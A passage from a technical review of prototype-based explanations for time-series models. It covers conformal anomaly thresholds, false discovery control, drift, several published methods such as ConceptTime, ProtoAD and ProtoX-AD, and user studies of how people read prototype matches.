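The "+1" keeps the p-value above zero, so the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration segments. This minimum is 0.005 with 199 segments but 0.048 with 20, which might be all that is available when a developer calibrates a rare prototype separately. With only 20 calibration segments, no segment can be flagged at the 2% level, however large its distance.

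Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a false-alarm rate like this 2% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A developer's one set of 199 may happen to contain few large distances, which makes the threshold too low for as long as the system runs. In this example, the actual false-alarm rate varies around 2% with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and roughly 15% of calibration sets give a rate above 3%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them can mean missing more anomalies.

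### Fifty segments at once

A recording usually contains many segments, and each one gets its own test. Testing 50 normal segments at the 2% level produces 50 × 0.02 = 1 false alarm on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, so a doctor would usually see at least one beat marked atypical even in a completely normal strip of 50.

Lowering the level to 0.1% would make false alarms rare, but 199 calibration segments can't produce a p-value that small. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

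$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then flags the k segments with the smallest p-values. α is the share of false alarms the user will tolerate. With 50 segments and α = 10%, a lone anomaly would need a p-value of 0.002 or less, which is again below the minimum possible value of 0.005. Three segments with p-values of 0.005 would all be flagged, because the threshold for three is 3/50 × 0.1 = 0.006. Flagging a single anomaly under these settings requires at least 499 calibration segments.

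Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Shuttle, a public data set, using 1,000 calibration examples. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false, against a target of 20%. They computed the scores with a general-purpose detector rather than prototypes, but the calculation after the score is the same.

A user may also want to know whether the recording as a whole is atypical. Fisher's method combines many p-values into one, but it assumes that they are independent, and p-values from the same calibration set aren't. If that set contains too few large distances, all 50 p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues show that when the test set is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal 5% false-positive rate becomes 20.5%. Their formula gives about 7% for 50 segments and 199 calibration segments. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure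 remains valid under this dependence, though again only on average over calibration sets.

### Overlapping windows and drifting data

The counting argument works only if the new segment and the calibration segments are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Time series often violate this condition, as Hennhöfer and colleagues acknowledge, because neighbouring readings depend on each other.

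Sliding windows make the problem severe. If a developer calibrates with 199 windows of 100 readings, each starting one reading after the last, the whole set covers only 298 readings, fewer than three separate windows would. The formula can still return 0.005, even though the smallest value it could return with three independent windows is 0.25. False alarms also cluster, because a single odd reading lies inside 100 consecutive windows. A monitor may raise no alarms for hours and then raise 100 over one glitch.

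Random splitting causes a related error. If a developer cuts a recording into overlapping windows and assigns them at random to training and calibration, nearly every calibration window has an almost identical neighbour in the training data, so the calibration distances are too small and the threshold is too low. Holding out whole recordings, and cutting them without overlap, avoids this. For medical data, holding out whole patients is safer still, because a new patient's heartbeats differ from the training data in ways that new heartbeats from a training patient do not.

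Drift breaks exchangeability even when no windows overlap. Suppose the calibration distances of a pump follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so that 2% of them exceed a threshold of 1.41. If the average distance rises to 1.2 as the pump wears in, about 15% of healthy segments will exceed that threshold.

One remedy is to give some calibration scores more weight than others when setting the threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns these weights over time and states a bound on false alarms that does not require exchangeability. But any threshold that adapts to recent data can also adapt to a fault. If a bearing fails slowly over a month and the calibration set is always the last week, each day's vibration will look typical of the days before it.

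The p-values can also reveal drift. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) uses the fact that p-values of exchangeable data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (after random tie-breaking) and depart from that pattern once the distribution changes. If a tenth of last week's segments had p-values below 0.02, either the pump has a fault or the calibration set is out of date, but the p-values alone aren't enough to determine which.

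### What the shares do far from every prototype

A classifier's confidence doesn't always fall when an input resembles none of the typical patterns, so it can't always replace the threshold. In the earlier example, a heartbeat and a burst of noise both got a share of 0.88. Whether confidence falls depends on the formula that turns distances into evidence.

In a one-dimensional example, the prototype for class A is at 0 and the prototype for class B is at 1. Each has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A distance d can be scored as −d, as −d², or with the logarithmic score that Małkus and colleagues use in ProtoTSNet, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) with ε = 0.0001. A softmax then turns the two class scores into shares, as in the classifiers above.

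An input at 0 lies exactly on prototype A. An input at −10 is far from both prototypes, at distances of 10 and 11. An input at 0.5 is halfway between them.

| Input | Nearest-prototype distance | Share of A from −d | Share of A from −d² | Share of A from log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.73 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

With plain distances, the share is the same at −10 as on the prototype, as it was for the noise and the heartbeat. With squared distances, the difference at −10 is 121 − 100 = 21, so the share of B is less than one in a billion. This share keeps shrinking as the input moves further away on this side, which raises the classifier's confidence. With the log score, both scores at −10 are close to 0 (0.0099 and 0.0082), so each class gets about half.

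ProSeNet's exponential score also ends at 0.50 for the same reason. That share is ambiguous too, even though it looks sensible, because the input at 0.5 also gets it. The input at 0.5 is close to both prototypes, so its class is uncertain, but it may be an ordinary blend of familiar patterns. Only the distance column distinguishes it from the input at −10.

This failure follows from the formulas, but no one has reported it in a trained network. Real classifiers have many prototypes and learned weights, and the encoder determines how close a strange signal is to each prototype. It may place a burst of noise right beside one, as the mean-only encoder did with the step and the pulse, and then no distance threshold will detect the noise.

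The same algebra applies to the forecaster ProtoTS, which computes its weights from plain distances. ProtoTS can give a day unlike any in the training data the same mixture of curves as an ordinary holiday, and the forecast will look just as definite.

### Judging a segment by what came before it

All the distances so far compare prototypes with a segment cut out of its recording. ConceptTime, the classifier by Abeywickrama and colleagues, instead measures how each segment differs from what a forecaster predicted for that moment.

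The forecaster is a small transformer that learns from unlabelled recordings. After each reading, it predicts the next one as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The surprise of a reading x is

$$s=\tfrac12\left(\log\sigma^2+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

averaged over the channels. It is high when the forecaster was both confident and wrong. If the prediction was 0 and the reading is 0.5, the surprise is 10.2 for σ = 0.1 but only 0.1 for σ = 1. An extra penalty during training keeps the predicted spread in line with the size of the actual errors, since otherwise σ would carry little meaning.

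Surprise distinguishes a flat segment after a spike from an identical one after a quiet stretch, which a direct comparison of the two cut-out segments cannot do. Suppose five readings of 0 follow a quiet stretch, where the forecaster predicts 0 with σ = 0.1. The first reading has a surprise of −2.3, the lowest possible for that σ. If the same five readings instead follow a spike, after which the forecaster has learned to expect a second wave and predicts 1 with σ = 0.2, the first reading has a surprise of 10.9.

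After a few flat readings, though, the forecaster may start to predict more of them, so a long fault can look typical everywhere except at its start.

#### From surprise to prototypes

ConceptTime uses the surprise in several steps:

1. **Place the boundaries.** Choose the cuts so that the total surprise at the cuts is as large as possible, with every segment between 8 and 40 readings long. The developer fixes the number of segments in advance.
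2. **Describe each segment** by a signature, a list of 2C + 13 numbers for C channels. It includes the average predictions and their variances, the segment's length, the shape of the prediction errors, and the timing and size of the surprise.
3. **Cluster the signatures** of the unlabelled training segments into 8, 16 or 32 groups. The centres are the prototypes, which the paper calls concepts.
4. **Compare** each segment of a new input with the prototypes, and turn the distances into shares.
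5. **Classify** the sequence of shares with a small network, the only part that learns from labels.

A single-channel segment of 40 readings thus becomes 15 numbers, none of which is a reading. Abeywickrama and colleagues can display the training segments nearest to each prototype, but two segments may match because the forecaster predicted both well, even though their curves look quite different. In one comparison, a brain recording with a seizure and one without both contained well-predicted segments with different waveforms. A match therefore supports the claim that a segment behaved as expected, like the training segments it matched, but not the stronger claim that it looks like them.

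The signatures help with classification. On UCI-HAR, a set of smartphone motion recordings of six activities, a version that described each segment by its average predictions and variances reached 87.7% accuracy, while one that used statistics of the raw curve reached 42.7%. The full method reached 88.9%, compared with 97.3% for MiniRocket, a classifier that gives no explanations. On recordings for seizure detection, the full method and MiniRocket reached 98.4% and 98.3%.

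#### The fidelity score

For an input with K segments, ConceptTime combines the nearest-prototype distances $d_j$, which it keeps separately from the shares, into a fidelity score,

$$F(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K}d_j\right)$$

where τ is the median distance in the training data. A score near 1 means that all the segments lie on prototypes. An ordinary input, whose segments lie at about the median distance, scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

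Fidelity here measures how well the prototypes describe the input. It differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model did.

Because the score averages the segments' distances, it can be high even when one segment lies far from every prototype, although Abeywickrama and colleagues write that a high score means every segment lies close to some prototype. In an input of 5 segments, suppose four are at distance τ and one, which contains a fault, is at 5τ. The score is 0.17, clearly below the 0.37 it would be if all five were at τ. But a sleep recording of 3,000 readings, with at most 40 readings per segment, has at least 75 segments, and one of them at 5τ lowers the score only from 0.37 to 0.35. A monitor that has to catch short faults in long recordings should also report the largest distance.

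The paper is also inconsistent about the distance. The main text divides each number in the signature by the spread of the prototype's own cluster, so a segment can be further from a loose cluster than from a tight one and still count as typical. The appendix's procedure for detecting unfamiliar inputs uses a plain Euclidean distance, which ignores the cluster's spread.

#### Tests with noise and with machines

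Abeywickrama and colleagues tested how well the distances separated clean UCI-HAR recordings from corrupted copies. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With added random noise, the AUROC for the distances rose from 0.864 at the lowest noise level to 0.992 at the highest. It stayed near chance for the classifier's confidence and for the distances in TOTEM and VQShape, two other methods that match segments to a fixed set of learned codes. Evidently, having prototypes is not enough to detect corrupted inputs, and detection depends heavily on what the distances measure.

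These corruptions were artificial. Random noise is unpredictable, so a method that looks for failed predictions can easily detect it. The other corruption, shuffling parts of the recording in time, also disrupts the order that a forecaster relies on.

An appendix reports a harder test on recordings from real machines, made under four operating conditions. The machines' bearings were healthy or had a fault in the inner or outer ring. For each of the 12 ordered pairs of conditions, the researchers trained ConceptTime on the first condition and tested whether they could use the distances to recognise recordings from the second.

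| Score | AUROC | Ordinary recordings flagged when 95% of shifted ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest prototype | 0.666 | 72% |
| Average surprise of the forecaster | 0.533 | 77% |
| Low confidence of the classifier | 0.528 | 94% |

The distance was the best of the six scores compared, but it would be hard to use in a factory because catching 95% of the unfamiliar recordings would also mean false alarms on 72% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC also varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.187.

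When the classifier was applied to another operating condition without retraining, its accuracy averaged 67.6% over the 12 pairs of conditions. With three classes to choose from, it classified 98.6% of recordings correctly when moved from condition B to D, but only 29.6% from A to D. A detector that flags every change of condition would give a warning in both cases, although it would be useful only for the move from A to D. The published detection results are averages over all pairs, so they don't show whether the large distances occurred where the classifier failed.

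Retraining only the small classifier on 5% of the new labels, with the forecaster and prototypes unchanged, raised the average accuracy to 91.1%. The old prototypes could therefore still describe the new recordings usefully. The main change was in which class each sequence of prototypes indicated. The distance to the nearest prototype doesn't measure that change, so it may not give enough warning.

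### A detector whose prototypes don't set the score

ConceptTime computes its distances as a step in classifying an input. Other systems are built only to detect anomalies, and some of them display prototypes that have little or no effect on the decision.

*Prototypes as Explanation for Time Series Anomaly Detection* describes ProtoAD, an autoencoder trained only on regular data, on the assumption that it will reconstruct anomalies badly. Its prototypes are points in the same space as the compressed windows, and the usual penalties keep them near the data and apart from each other.

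According to the ProtoAD paper, the method scores each reading in a window from its reconstruction error, and the window takes the highest of these scores. The prototypes don't feed into the reconstruction, so deleting them after training would not change any score. A review by Narayanan and Bergen incorrectly describes ProtoAD as flagging windows that lie far from all prototypes. Displaying an anomaly beside its nearest prototype gives a useful comparison with regular data, but the distance between the two is not why the window was flagged.

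The results, as AUROC, show what adding prototypes to the training did to detection:

| Data | ProtoAD | Same design without prototypes | OmniAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sine wave | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| New York taxi passengers | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SMAP satellite | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mars rover | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Computer server | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The prototypes did not reduce performance, but performance in the first three rows was already low. For example, the score on a sine wave with added spikes was 0.54, barely better than chance.

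The paper's formula may partly explain the near-chance results on the two single-channel data sets, the sine wave and the taxi data. For several channels, the formula measures how far an error lies from the average error, but for a single channel it gives the height of the bell curve at that error, which is greatest at the average. If errors average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an ordinary error of 0.1 scores 8.0 and a huge one of 0.5 scores almost 0. Nearly every window contains at least one ordinary error, so nearly every window would get the same maximum score. However, the software may not follow the printed formula.

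The server data show why the choice of score matters. When the researchers plotted the compressed windows, the prototypes were grouped in one corner, and a larger cluster of test data had none. Detection was still excellent, at 0.95, because the autoencoder could reconstruct the windows. Judging by distance to the nearest prototype would have made many regular windows look suspicious.

### A detector that recognises imitation faults

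*ProtoX-AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues, 2026) uses its prototypes in the decision, but its score is still not a distance. The method starts with normal series and alters copies of them to imitate expected anomalies. For water leaks in Yorkshire, it multiplies a night's flow by about 1.5, 2.1 or 2.8 to imitate leaks of growing severity. The network learns prototypes for the unaltered series and for each kind of alteration, and a classifier uses the negative squared distances to these prototypes to identify the alteration.

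A new series goes in unaltered. The anomaly score is the classification loss for the correct answer:

$$\text{score}(x)=-\log\left(\text{share of "unaltered"}\right)$$

The score is 0.1 if the classifier gives "unaltered" a share of 0.9, but 2.3 if that share is only 0.1 because the night's flow looks as if someone had doubled it. The nearest prototype then indicates the kind of anomaly, which distance from normal data alone would not. A decoder draws that prototype as a curve.

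Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues compared this design with the same kind of network without prototypes, three simple detectors, and a version in which a network learns the alterations instead of people designing them. The figures are AUROC scores. For the leak data, they labeled a night anomalous if its flow exceeded the 80th or the 95th percentile.

| Data | ProtoX-AD | No prototypes | Best simple detector | ProtoX-AD, learned alterations |
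|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial plateaus with bumps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.830 |
| Global temperature, GISTEMP source | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Global temperature, gcag source | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.867 | 0.566 |
| Water flow, 80th percentile | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.470 |
| Water flow, 95th percentile | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.472 |

Prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly when the alterations were designed by hand, except on one temperature source. Detection became much worse with learned alterations, falling slightly below chance on the water data. The explanations also failed, because many anomalous series matched the prototype for normal ones.

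The good results depend on guessing correctly what the anomalies look like. In the temperature data, a year counts as anomalous if its average differs from the baseline by more than 0.25 degrees, and the designed alterations shift the whole year up or down. A threshold on the year's average would also identify the anomalous years. Similarly, the anomalies in the leak data consist of high flow, and the alterations raise the flow. A simple detector did about as well on these data.

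The derivation with two prototypes suggests that an anomaly unlike the simulated ones might be scored as typical. If the prototype for unaltered flow is at 0, the one for leaks is at 1, and a new night is at −10, on the side away from the leaks, then under squared distances "unaltered" gets a share of almost 1 and the anomaly score is almost 0. A meter stuck at zero might be such a case, since every alteration in the leak experiment raises the flow. That depends on where the encoder places that night, which these tests can't show because all their anomalies have high flow.

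ProtoX-AD's prototypes were also closer to the inputs they explained than those of KMEx, which displays a real training example. On the gcag data with seven prototypes per class, the average difference per reading was 0.099 for ProtoX-AD and 0.132 for KMEx. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues note that their decoded curves are smoother than real examples. That smoothness alone may explain part of the gap, because a smooth curve avoids the double penalty for misplaced peaks that made the flat line closer to the pulse than a late copy of the pulse was.

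### Atypical is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect measure of typicality would show only whether the input resembles the training data. Users tend to want to know whether something is wrong with the patient or the machine, and whether the model's output is wrong.

Many atypical inputs are harmless. In the taxi data used to test ProtoAD, the labelled anomalies are extreme passenger counts on public holidays. These days are rare and matter for scheduling taxis, but the sensors worked and people behaved normally for a holiday. A detector would be right to flag these days as atypical, but an operator would be wrong to send out a repair crew in response.

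The probability that a flagged segment is faulty also depends on how common faults are. Suppose 1% of segments contain a real fault, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of normal segments. Of 10,000 segments, the 100 with faults produce 90 alarms and the 9,900 normal ones produce 198. Fewer than a third of the alarms are real, even though they all have p-values of 0.02 or less. A p-value of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean that a segment has a 98% chance of being faulty.

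The opposite error arises when the training data already contain faults. *Prototypes as Explanation for Time Series Anomaly Detection* acknowledges that the satellite and rover recordings used with ProtoAD contained them. If a fault occurred often enough, training may give it its own prototype, and each recurrence will then match almost perfectly. The matrix profile is even more prone to this error, since a fault that happened just twice has a close neighbour. ConceptTime could make the same error. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a prototype may reflect a sensor artefact as easily as a physiological event.

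A few faults in the calibration set are enough to make the test miss new ones. Suppose 4 of the 199 calibration segments contain faults and have very large distances. A new fault with a larger distance than all 195 normal segments, but a smaller one than those four, gets a p-value of (1 + 4)/200 = 0.025, so it is classed as typical at the 2% level. Someone should therefore check the most distant calibration segments before using them, although removing all of them would lower the threshold and flag rare healthy cases more often.

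Finally, the model can misclassify an entirely typical input, such as one of the nearly identical heartbeats with different labels. Here the classifier's confidence is more informative than the distance, because confidence falls when classes have similar scores.

On the seizure data, Abeywickrama and colleagues ranked the test inputs from most to least trustworthy and averaged the error rate of the top-ranked inputs over every possible cutoff. Ranking by fidelity gave an average error of 1.06%, and ranking by the classifier's confidence gave 0.14%. On the noisy motion recordings, however, distance detected the corruption, while confidence performed close to chance. A system that reports only one of the two scores will miss errors that the other would have revealed.

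## Testing the explanations on models and on people

A developer who shows a doctor a new heartbeat beside a ventricular prototype may be claiming that the network used the similarity between them, that the doctor will see it too, or that seeing it will help the doctor decide. Each claim needs its own test because any of them can be true without the others. For example, ProtoAD's prototypes may resemble the input without contributing to the anomaly score, and a doctor may find a match convincing but make a worse decision because of it.

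### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

Deletion tests check whether an explanation reflects the model's computation. The tester removes parts of each input, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's accuracy after each step. If the model relied on the highest-ranked parts, accuracy should fall early. The usual summary is the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better.

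Suppose every input has four segments. Deleting them in the order given by one ranking lowers accuracy from 100% to 60% after the first deletion and to 50% after the second, where it stays. With another ranking, accuracy is 100%, 90%, 70% and 50% after the four deletions. The areas under the two accuracy curves are 0.59 and 0.84. The smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner, so the first ranking is better at finding the segments that matter most to the model's accuracy.

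Abeywickrama and colleagues ran this test on their classifier ConceptTime. They ranked segments by closeness to the nearest prototype, which they call fidelity, and compared this ranking with several others, including one from GradientSHAP, an attribution method based on the classifier's gradients. Fidelity had the lowest area on the Epilepsy data, at 0.804. On the UCI-HAR motion recordings, GradientSHAP did best, with 0.411 against 0.418 for fidelity. Both did better than a random order on both data sets, while two methods that learn which time steps to mask did not.

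This is some evidence that the classifier depends on the segments its prototypes describe best, but the result may have a simpler cause. A segment close to one prototype usually has lopsided shares, such as 0.9 and 0.1, while a segment far from all of them may have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Deleting the close segment removes a stronger signal from the classifier's input, so accuracy may fall faster even if both segments are equally relevant to the class.

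#### The trouble with a deleted segment

Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. For example, the readings (5, 5, 6, 7, 6, 5) form a small bump of height 2. Deleting the peak and the reading after it by setting them to zero gives (5, 5, 6, 0, 0, 5), which has a sudden drop of 6. The model's output may change because of the drop rather than the missing peak. Filling the gap with a level line avoids the drop, but a heartbeat classifier may have learned that a level line means a pause. Any filling adds a pattern of its own, and the test can't separate the effect of that pattern from the effect of the deletion.

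ConceptTime's test has a similar problem, although it doesn't alter the signal itself. It deletes a segment by setting all its prototype shares to zero, but the shares of a real segment always add up to one. Abeywickrama and colleagues repeated the test on the Epilepsy data with even shares in place of zeros. Both rankings still beat the random order, with areas of 0.751 for fidelity and 0.763 for GradientSHAP, compared with 0.788 for the random order. They also beat it when the replacement was the average training shares at that position. So the result doesn't depend on the impossible zeros, though a recording in which most segments have even shares is still unlike any real one.

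The improvement from 0.804 to 0.751 can't be interpreted on its own. Once every segment has been replaced, the classifier always receives the same input and gives the same answer. Seizures are one of the five original classes in the Epilepsy data. If the classes are equally large, accuracy must end at 20% when that answer is "seizure" and at 80% when it is "no seizure". Areas are therefore comparable only between rankings that use the same replacement.

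A more basic limit is that deletion tests where the evidence was but not which prototype it resembled. ConceptTime's deletion score would stay the same even if a faulty display showed the wrong prototype beside every segment. A developer can test the match itself by swapping a segment for another that has the same nearest prototype at about the same distance, and then for one that matches a different prototype. If the match captures what the model used, the first swap should change the output much less than the second.

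### Planting a pattern

Researchers can also test an explanation on artificial series where they know the right answer. They plant a pattern that separates the classes, surround it with noise, train the model and check whether the explanation finds the pattern. Małkus and colleagues used this test and found that one of ProtoTSNet's prototypes extended into random signal.

Planted patterns can also show how good a score could possibly be. Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, created noisy series from four basic shapes, two in each of two classes. They compared three ways of explaining a classifier:

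- **real examples**, the training series nearest to the centres of clusters in the network's last convolutional layer;
- **built-in prototypes**, which follow the design by Gee and colleagues and which the classifier itself uses;
- **separate prototypes**, which come from an autoencoder trained alongside a finished classifier.

Their score measures how much the pattern of neighbours among the series changes when the nearest prototype or example replaces each series, so lower is better. The four true shapes scored 3.7, the separate prototypes 4.3, and the other two methods 4.7. Planting the true shapes revealed that even a perfect set of prototypes scores 3.7, which makes 4.3 look rather good. The differences between the methods are less certain, because the scores varied between training runs with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.7.

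The tester knows what separates the classes, but not what the network learned. Suppose one class contains the pulse P = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) in noise that averages zero, and the other class contains only noise. The pulse also raises the average of the series, so a network could classify well from the average alone. If it did, an explanation that showed P would pass the test but be wrong about the network. To prevent this, the tester can add a flat segment with the same total as P to the other class, so the average no longer helps. A hand-wired network, like the one Kechris and colleagues built, avoids the problem entirely.

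### Which curves look alike to people

A match can reflect the model's computation exactly and still look wrong to a reader. In *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues tested which distance measures agree with people's judgements of similarity. They showed participants a stretch of brain recording and four other stretches, and asked which of the four was most similar to the first. They didn't tell participants what "similar" meant or what the data were.

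Each of two experiments had 18 participants, mostly from technical fields, who made 20 choices with each of three kinds of chart. In the first experiment, two of the four candidates came from a search with the Euclidean distance and two from a search with DTW. In the second, they came from the Euclidean distance with and without z-normalisation. The charts were:

- an ordinary line chart;
- a horizon graph, which cuts the vertical range into bands, colours them and lays them on top of one another to save space;
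- a colourfield, a strip whose colour shows the value at each moment.

People's choices agreed with DTW more when they used horizon graphs than when they used line charts or colourfields. Their choices tended not to agree with the z-normalised distance when they used horizon graphs, but seemed to when they used the other two charts. This is probably because a small change in level can push part of a curve into a different band of the horizon graph, which changes its colour and makes it conspicuous.

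A developer could therefore choose z-normalised matching and get users' approval for the results shown as line charts. If the developer then switched to horizon graphs to save space, the same matches could look wrong, even though the model had not changed.

The experiments cover only cases where the measures disagree. Gogolou and colleagues began with 202 candidate stretches and kept only those for which none of one measure's five best matches was among the other's ten best, about 30 for each experiment. The results indicate which measure's matches people prefer when the measures disagree, but not how often an ordinary match would look right to them.

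Earlier studies are also inconclusive. Gogolou and colleagues report that Eichmann and Zgraggen found DTW came closest to people's rankings of simple sketched patterns, whereas Correll and Gleicher found that no single algorithm could match human judgements. The sketches were much simpler than brain recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

Experts may apply rules that no distance measure captures. The neuroscientists who supplied the recordings explained that the height of an epileptic spike can vary between patients, but could not say by how much. Sometimes a spike was too small to count, and they could judge this only from the background activity before and after it.

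#### Axes and chart size

The choice of vertical axis can make the same two curves look identical or completely different. The ripple from the earlier comparison is the pulse P divided by 100. If the software fits each axis to its own data, the two curves look the same, because this scaling has the same visual effect as z-normalisation. If both share an axis from 0 to 2 on a chart 60 pixels high, the pulse fills the chart and the ripple rises by 0.6 of a pixel. Stretching every segment to the width of its panel similarly hides differences in duration.

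Chart height also affects how accurately people read a time series. In *Sizing the Horizon*, Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009) asked people to estimate differences between values in line charts and horizon graphs of various sizes. As the charts became shorter, accuracy at certain points dropped by significantly different amounts for the two types. Participants read values rather than judging likeness, so the study only hints at how well people judge matches, although they also have to judge the height of spikes when doing so. *Visual Stenography* (2025) notes more generally that the statistical patterns in a series can differ from the visual patterns in its line chart.

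A test of whether matches look right should use the display that people will see, with the same axes and chart size, because the result may not hold for another display of the same matches.

### Whether people can use the prototypes

Obermair and colleagues also tested their three kinds of explanation on 75 students and researchers who work on safety-critical systems. Each participant saw four labelled curves, two per class, from one method, then labelled 15 new series from each of two data sets, one of single heartbeats and one of the artificial shapes. Guessing would be right half the time. Excluding repeat attempts and participants who scored below half left 2,190 answers from 73 people.

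| Explanation shown | Heartbeats | Artificial shapes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prototypes | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Real examples | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Built-in prototypes | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

The separate prototypes were smoother than real examples, which may have helped people see the shape through the noise. Real examples in turn did better than the built-in prototypes, which sometimes looked unlike the series people had to label. Whether generated patterns are easier to learn from than real ones therefore depends heavily on the quality of the generated curve.

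The separate prototypes' lead over real examples is less certain than the paper claims. Obermair and colleagues point to confidence intervals that don't overlap, with margins of 2.2 and 2.4 percentage points. But 2,190 answers split between three methods is about 730 each. With that many answers, their formula gives margins of about 3 points, and the intervals just overlap. The formula also treats all answers as independent, although each person gave 30 of them. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the 5.5-point difference between the two methods has a margin of about 7 points. The 12-point lead over the built-in prototypes would still be larger than its margin after this correction.

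Practice had a similar effect to the choice of method. People who completed more than one survey improved by 6.8% on the heartbeats and 5.1% on the artificial shapes in later attempts.

The ranking also shows why the claims need separate tests. The method that helped people most uses prototypes that play no part in the classifier's decision. Training only encourages the classifier to give each series and its reconstruction the same class. People were helped least by the prototypes that a classifier used for its decisions. A developer relying on this table alone would choose an explanation that teaches the classes well but reveals little about how the classifier works.

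#### Predicting what the model will answer

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its output, a method called forward simulation. They randomly assigned 65 volunteers at the University of Bergen, all informatics students or researchers, to three groups. The first group saw six prototypes, three real series from each class. The second also saw counterfactuals, versions of those series altered so that the classifier changed its answer. The third saw both and could also edit the series and see how the classifier's output changed.

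The three data sets contained 24-hour curves of Italian electricity demand (summer or winter), pedestrian counts on a Melbourne street (weekday or weekend) and power use at a car-charging station (weekday or weekend). For each data set, participants predicted the classifier's answer for ten new series.

| Shown during training | Electricity | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
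| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Both, with editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

People who were given more information did no better, and may have done worse. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who saw only prototypes found a rule of thumb that usually worked, such as looking for a sharp dip at the start of the pedestrian curve. People who could edit the series may have found exceptions to such a rule and abandoned it without finding a better one. All three groups spent roughly 15 minutes, so those with more to look at had less time for each item.

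Much of the difference comes from the car-charging data, where the classifier was right only 57% of the time although 74% of the days belonged to one class. Its answers may have had little pattern for people to find. Without that data set, the averages are about 73%, 72% and 68%. The groups had only 16 to 24 people per data set, and scores within them varied widely, so the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

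On the other two data sets, the classifier was 98% and 96% accurate, so predicting its answer was nearly the same as predicting the season or the day. Ten random series would include on average 0.2 and 0.4 classifier errors, too few to show whether anyone had learned where the classifier goes wrong. A better test would include many of its errors on purpose.

Participants in the Bergen study could not look back at the prototypes while answering, so the task also tested their memory. In both studies, people learned from a fixed set of curves for each class. They never saw an input beside its nearest prototype, which is how a match would normally appear. The study of the forecaster ProtoTS came closer, since its explanations were for individual forecasts.

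### Liking an explanation and being misled by it

Obermair and colleagues write that participants "preferred" one method, but they measured correct answers. Reporting preference as if it were accuracy is more dangerous, because people can like a display that makes a task easy even if it tells them nothing about the model. Suppose a motion classifier replaced its prototype curves with drawings, such as a person climbing stairs, and printed a similarity score above each one. Users could predict its answer almost perfectly by choosing the drawing with the highest score, and they would probably rate the display as clear. But they would have no way to notice if the input's curve looked nothing like stair climbing.

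A match that looks good may also persuade people to accept a wrong answer, a risk Abeywickrama and colleagues call false reassurance. Håvardstun and colleagues cite a study by Ford and Keane that did not involve time series. In that study, examples helped people judge correct classifications, but people had significant difficulty with misclassifications in an unfamiliar domain.

Average accuracy can hide this harm. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 heartbeats correctly. A doctor working alone gets 75 of those 90 right, and 5 of the 10 that the model gets wrong, for a total of 80. If convincing matches lead the doctor to accept all of the model's answers, the total rises to 90. Accuracy improves by 10 points, although the doctor now catches none of the model's errors instead of half of them.

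Studies should report people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They also need a group that sees the model's answer without a matching training example, because otherwise a gain from seeing the answer looks like a gain from the explanation. Another group could see a randomly chosen training example of the predicted class instead of the nearest one. If this group trusts the model as much as the group shown the nearest example, the similarity between the curves isn't what persuades people.

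### Asking people to recognise an atypical input

None of these studies tested whether people can tell when an input resembles no known pattern. Obermair et al. and Håvardstun et al. took every test series from the same data sets as the prototypes and had participants choose between two classes. Gogolou et al. asked for the most similar of four candidates, so participants had to pick one even if none looked like the query. A nearest-prototype search likewise returns a prototype even when none is similar to the input.

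Håvardstun and colleagues could have tested this with small changes, by mixing in days from a different kind of meter and offering "none of these" as an answer. For the heartbeat data, the "unknown" class that the network never saw would serve the same purpose. The study would have to count false alarms as well as misses, since someone who always answers "none of these" catches every atypical input. It should also compare people who see the distance to the nearest prototype with people who see only the two curves.
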